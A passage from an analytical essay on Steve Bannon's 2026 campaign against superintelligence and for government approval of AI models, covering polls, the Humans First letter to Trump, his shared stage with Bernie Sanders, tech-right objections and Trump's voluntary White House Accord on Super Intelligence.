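Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, told Nguyen that such a document helped put pressure on lawmakers. She said her union could press them about child safety by itself, but they would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some of its usual opponents joined in. Meanwhile, FLI was spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, though as a charity it could not campaign for candidates.

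It also published another poll, in which 1,004 likely voters had to choose between opposing statements. Sixty-nine per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proved it safe. The two polls used different samples and questions, so the rise from 64 per cent does not show that opinion had hardened.

### The letter to Trump

In May 2026 Bannon signed an open letter to Trump from Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns for government control of powerful AI. The letter had more than 60 signatures. The group's chairwoman is Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement, and Allen is a senior fellow there. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* counted around three dozen church leaders among the signatories. FLI's Jason Van Beek also signed.

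The letter supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before companies deploy potentially dangerous frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes the letter's comparison with nuclear materials, which governments strictly control, and with aircraft, which must be certified. According to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*, the dangers the letter lists include attacks on infrastructure and the financial system, election interference, and biological threats. A model could cause any of these without being superintelligent.

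Approval was the contentious part, since it would let officials keep a model off the market, while testing would only show them what the model could do. Axios reported that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level". Its demand was more practical than the Statement's because it was for a specific action by a named official, but it was also weaker because a company could release any model that passed.

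Within days of the letter, FLI again released a poll, reporting that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The figure covers only testing, the less disputed half of the letter's request.

### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, had been moving towards the same position. In March he announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, and in April he brought together American and Chinese researchers to discuss what he called the "existential threat" of AI. At that event Tegmark said he had begun to joke with his wife about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). On 3 September Sanders floated a ban on superintelligence.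 Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, in language very close to Bannon's, that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that FLI hosted in Washington. The conference aimed to persuade Congress to work faster, according to Javaid (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reported that the two agreed that unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was moving too slowly. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* noted that AI chief executives were themselves calling for a slowdown, while Trump wanted to accelerate.

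Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. Sanders, a legislator, had arranged a briefing for the following day with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. Bannon was pressing Trump to act without Congress, although the conference was meant to hurry Congress along. The Humans First letter had already called for an executive order in May.

### Whether the demands fit together

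By now Bannon had backed both a ban on developing superintelligence and government approval of powerful models before release. The two measures cover different dangers. A company that built a superintelligence and kept it for its own research would break the ban, but might never need approval if it didn't release the model. A system could also escape or do damage during testing, before release. The approval requirement would cover a model that helps criminals attack a power grid, while the Statement would not apply because the model is not superintelligent.

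A government could prohibit superintelligence and license dangerous models that fall short of it. The two policies conflict only if the licensing office makes the final decision. Officials might then approve a superintelligence that had passed all their tests, even though scientists still disagreed about it and most of the public did not want it. To be consistent, Bannon has to treat approval as an addition to the prohibition that cannot override it.

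His preference for executive action is harder to reconcile with what he signed. An order is quick, and it suits Bannon because his best asset is that the president watches his show. But Trump or a successor could revoke it in a day, and companies would challenge in court any licensing scheme that Congress had not authorised. A statute takes longer to pass but is much harder to undo. One of the Declaration's principles is also that major decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". Bannon could reply that the principle is meant to stop leaders from imposing AI on people, and that an order holding AI back would protect their right to decide. That argument works for a temporary halt, but it is a poor defence of a permanent system in which one president decides which models are safe.

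Sanders and Bannon are furthest apart on China. A prohibition in one country would not stop a laboratory in another, and the Statement does not address how to make it international. Sanders wants the two governments to cooperate. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, reported that he was "surprised and delighted" that Trump and Xi Jinping might discuss AI safety. Bannon would rather restrict China. Export controls might give Washington something to trade for an agreement, but they could also convince Beijing that the real aim is to keep China behind. An American ban would be easier to defend if the two men agreed on how to deal with China.

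Signing these documents did not oblige Bannon to campaign, spend money or withhold support from anyone. The Declaration commits him only loosely, even as a statement of opinion. The Statement is short enough to hold him to. If Trump approved a superintelligence based on government tests alone, Bannon would have to oppose the decision or abandon the position he signed.

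## Responses on the right and in AI safety, and what the alliance changed

Bannon's campaign exposed a split in the coalition that elected Trump. In *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Mitchell (2026) described four groups competing for the president's attention: technology investors and their friends in government, populists worried about jobs, family groups worried about children, and national security conservatives worried about China. When she discussed the article on War Room, she told Bannon that everyone else was united against the investors (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). The other groups all resented the investors' influence, but few of them wanted everything Bannon wanted.

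### The tech right

The tech right consists of technology investors, executives and officials allied with Trump who favour fast AI development and light regulation. Sacks gave up his White House post in March 2026. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government, noted that Trump had just made him co-chair of the president's science council, on which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc Andreessen also sit. Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign. His firm has since backed a $100 million political fund that opposes strict AI safeguards.

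Their main argument is about competition with China. According to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, the White House and many Democrats in Washington have presented AI as the space race of a new Cold War. If the country with the best AI will also have the strongest economy and army, delay is dangerous, and a three-month government review could use up most of a narrow lead. Bannon would cut off China's chips, which might widen the lead, but he doesn't say how much of it America could safely give up for testing.

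Sacks has a better argument, which is that mild rules can become strict. In May 2026 the White House was considering a voluntary testing scheme. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relays a Politico report that Sacks warned Trump the scheme would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Bannon signed the Humans First letter calling for compulsory approval that same week, which is some evidence for Sacks's concern. However, the risk that a rule will become stricter only matters if the stricter rule would be bad.

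Sacks also accuses Anthropic of frightening people for profit. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his charge that the company was pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would burden its competitors. The worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision the following spring to restrict access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, because the restriction meant turning customers away.

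In November 2025 he went further and blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good. She named Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Tallinn co-founded FLI, and Buterin gave it a large cryptocurrency donation in 2021.

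Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed opinion. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two populations live under different governments and read different news, so the gap can't show how much the donors changed opinion. A blogger who defends effective altruism told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. Sacks's theory also doesn't explain Bannon, who was attacking Silicon Valley's hopes of immortality years before he worked with FLI.

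### Conservatives who distrust the companies

Rachel Bovard, a prominent conservative voice on AI policy, comes closest to Bannon's religious view. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* quotes her calling transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity" in a speech at NatCon. She thinks chatbots may open "portals" to evil, and that Silicon Valley's materialists cannot see this evil because they don't believe in it. But she told the conference not to "cower in a Luddite crouch", and she supports AI in medicine, transport and research. She objects when AI replaces human knowledge, relationships or craft. A ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent this, because companies already sell chatbots that can replace them.

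Family groups mostly want a say in the decisions. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that Silicon Valley should not decide moral and religious questions, and proposed a council through which religious Americans could advise the White House. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation thought the disagreement was really about human nature, since people who believe in souls and people who think humans are "ultimately programmable" have different ideas of a good life.

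The national security conservatives disagree about regulation. Hawley, like Bannon, wants to stop American chips and AI technology from reaching China. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, shares Bannon's distrust of the AI companies and wants them to be transparent and accountable. But he also shares Sacks's fear of losing to China, and he told Mitchell that too much regulation could let China win the race.

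Jon Stokes, who wrote the Blaze article, distrusts both the companies and most of their critics. He is a Christian and the chief technology officer of an AI start-up, and he doesn't believe in superintelligence. He compares talk of summoning demons to boys frightening each other with ghost stories. He suspects Altman and Amodei of exaggerating what AI will do to jobs because investors reward them for it, and he thinks the big laboratories use talk of danger to argue that only they can be trusted. He would rather spread power by letting anyone run and modify AI models.

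His criticism exposes a problem for Bannon, who wants both to break up the technology giants and to have developers seek government approval. Approval costs money, so it could protect the giants from smaller competitors. Officials could also abuse the power to approve models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relayed critics' fears that the administration would block models it considered "woke" or demand favours from their makers. But Stokes's remedy depends on his being right about superintelligence, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

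### Bannon's warning about votes

To Republicans who don't care about transhumanism, Bannon makes the more practical argument that AI will cost them elections. On his show he called it "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and predicted major Republican losses in 2026 and 2028 if Trump kept promoting it, according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*, which relays an ABC News report. In December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described how close Trump had grown to the industry. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Trump answered his texts at any hour. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025), which summarizes the Axios article, reports that Bannon thinks this alliance would unite the left and right against the president.

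The next month Bannon told Mitchell that fear of losing jobs to AI was a major reason for Trump's decline among Gen Z. She reported that Trump's approval in that group had dropped 42 points in a year. Young voters had plenty of other reasons to change their minds, though, and her article cites no survey that asked them why. Even Allen told her that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs, though he thought it might as the models improved.

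Republicans lost the House in November 2026, as Bannon had warned. But a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the result alone can't show how many votes AI changed. The behaviour of Republican politicians before the election is better evidence for him. Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*, a podcast from the liberal New Republic, discussed how Trump's outbursts about AI were undermining his party's efforts to appear concerned about it. Those efforts suggest that Republicans thought AI was unpopular with voters.

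FLI's May 2026 poll of Republican voters also supports Bannon's position. It found that 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. That power is close to the approval system Bannon had asked for. But the question was about models that do pose a threat, and in practice officials and companies would argue about whether a model did. FLI also campaigns for such rules, and Kahn gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording.

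Republican opinion on superintelligence is less clear, as FLI's 2025 poll suggested. Someone can favour safety tests and still want the technology. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI for children's online safety, told Mitchell that the groups opposed to the accelerationists made up at least 80 per cent of Trump's base, but cited no poll.

None of these figures measures War Room's audience. FLI surveyed Republican voters in general, and the published results do not show where they got their opinions. Bannon may have persuaded some of them, or he may have noticed what they already thought. Either way, he has more potential supporters in his party than the White House's policies suggest.

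### The alliance from the AI safety side

The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations and writers who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, has much to gain from a broadcaster like Bannon. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress throughout 2026, so any law or executive order needed Republican support. Many of the people warning about AI are secular and work in or near Silicon Valley, which War Room's listeners have learned to distrust, but Bannon can give those listeners the same warning in words they trust.

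FLI has pursued this strategy most openly. Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, told Kahn that opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right". He said Republicans want "common sense guardrails" like anyone else when a technology harms their children and communities. Open Philanthropy, which Sacks's chief source ranked as by far the largest funder in the field, told Roytburg that leaders "across the political spectrum" saw unprecedented risks in AI and that it backed nonpartisan work on those risks.

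There is also a defensive reason. Many Americans came to follow their party on climate change, and if the same happened with AI safety, half the country might reject the evidence out of loyalty. Few Republicans would dismiss a warning from Bannon as left-wing. In January Allen told Mitchell that Bernie Sanders might end up working with Blackburn or DeSantis. By September Sanders and Bannon were speaking at the same conference. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, took this as a sign that AI was scrambling old political alliances.

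Bannon's record is the most obvious drawback. He served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a congressional subpoena, and in 2025 he pleaded guilty to defrauding donors to a border-wall campaign. He has also hinted at plans to give Trump a third term, which the Constitution forbids. He is also careless with facts about AI. Stokes complains that Bannon will tell any reporter that AI is draining the aquifers, when data centres use a fraction of one per cent of the country's fresh water. Stokes has a commercial interest in the industry, but if he is right, the claim is easy to rebut and Bannon's allies gain nothing when he repeats it.

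One defence of the alliance is that people who sign a statement endorse its words, not each other. Bannon's name did not deter Susan Rice, the teachers' union or Sanders. That is decent evidence that the harm from his involvement has been tolerable, though there is no public record of who saw his name and declined.

The difference in aims is more serious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an atheist and one of the best-known writers on AI risk, expects a superintelligence to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Bannon told Stokes "we are summoning the demon". Both want the companies to stop, but proof that a superintelligence could be controlled would do much more to satisfy Yudkowsky than Bannon. Open Philanthropy also funds research at OpenAI and Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend. Bannon is unlikely to welcome that work, since he calls the heads of both companies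 horsemen of the apocalypse.

At NatCon, Bovard gave the conservative view of such bargains: "Coalitions are only means, not ends." AI safety groups could accept that. Bannon would keep a halt in place longer than they would, but that hardly matters unless they need his help to decide when to end it.

The alliance was meant to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, but it could have the opposite effect if Democrats came to see the danger as Bannon's personal obsession. Sanders's involvement makes that less likely. So far the clearer split is among Republicans. Axios described the Humans First letter as putting "a vocal faction of the MAGA base" at odds with the White House. This split could make a Republican's position on AI safety a sign of whether they prefer Bannon or Musk, but Republicans can take either side without leaving their party.

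### The order that Trump did not sign

Bannon's call to Blackburn links him to the 2025 Senate vote more closely than any evidence links him to Trump's AI decisions in 2026, most of which have better-documented causes.

By May 2026 the administration was considering government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the change to Anthropic's model Mythos. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the government early access to their models.

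Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. They had started well before Humans First published its letter on 18 May, so the letter can't have prompted the order. The week before the letter, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one for approving medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

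Three days after the letter, Trump indefinitely postponed signing the order while executives were on their way to Washington for the ceremony. Kahn reports that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had all called him. Musk, whose power Bannon had once played down, had helped to stop the order. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the order. Bannon and his allies had asked for compulsory approval, but Trump would not yet agree even to voluntary testing.

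### From "hoax" to the Accord

Public alarm grew that September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning had spread so widely when many similar ones had not. Trump may watch War Room, but he had plainly not adopted its view of AI. On 14 September, the day before Bannon spoke at FLI's conference in Washington, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

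Sacks sided with Trump. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reported that Sacks had suggested someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Hallas also credited the resignation with sparking the new interest in AI reform, which makes it an alternative explanation to Bannon's campaign for what followed.

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to the accord, it might make sense to turn the steps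 into law "over time", the kind of drift that Sacks had feared in May.

Zuckerberg had more to do with the Accord's origins than Bannon did. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the Accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. He had helped stop government testing in May, and in September he offered Trump a version in which the companies would arrange the checks themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

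Zuckerberg's role does not explain why Trump wanted an agreement. The White House meeting took place five weeks before the midterms, and Rugaber and his co-authors describe it as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Bannon had spent a year encouraging those fears and warning that they would lead to lost votes, so he probably contributed to the pressure, as did Coxon's resignation and local opposition to data centres. Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown, said at the White House that the technology had "very real risks". Nobody has found a way to separate Bannon's influence from that of these other people and events.

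Conservative media were divided. Bolt's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) presented the Accord as a success for the president, while The Patriot Post's *Will ‘Self-Policing’ Be Sufficient for ‘Super Intelligence’?* (2026) asked whether voluntary promises were enough. Bannon does not seem to have responded in any widely reported way, though he may well have discussed it on his show. The Accord was a defeat by the standard of the letter he signed in May, because it was voluntary and gave the government no power to withhold approval. Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the signatories, so all three companies run by Bannon's horsemen had agreed to police themselves.

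The administration also began calling AI in general "super intelligence", which could hurt Bannon's campaign. A voter who hears that he wants to prohibit superintelligence may now think he wants to ban chatbots.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would join it. Bessent had led much of the government's response to Mythos, so the choice of members points to security concerns that began that spring and gives no sign of a concession to the populists.

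Trump's language softened in November. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave America far behind China. Bannon would have had reason to welcome this change from "hoax". Trump had moved towards admitting that AI was dangerous, but he did not accept Bannon's remedy. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

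The Accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the Accord still gives neither the auditors nor the government the power to keep a model off the market if an auditor finds it dangerous.
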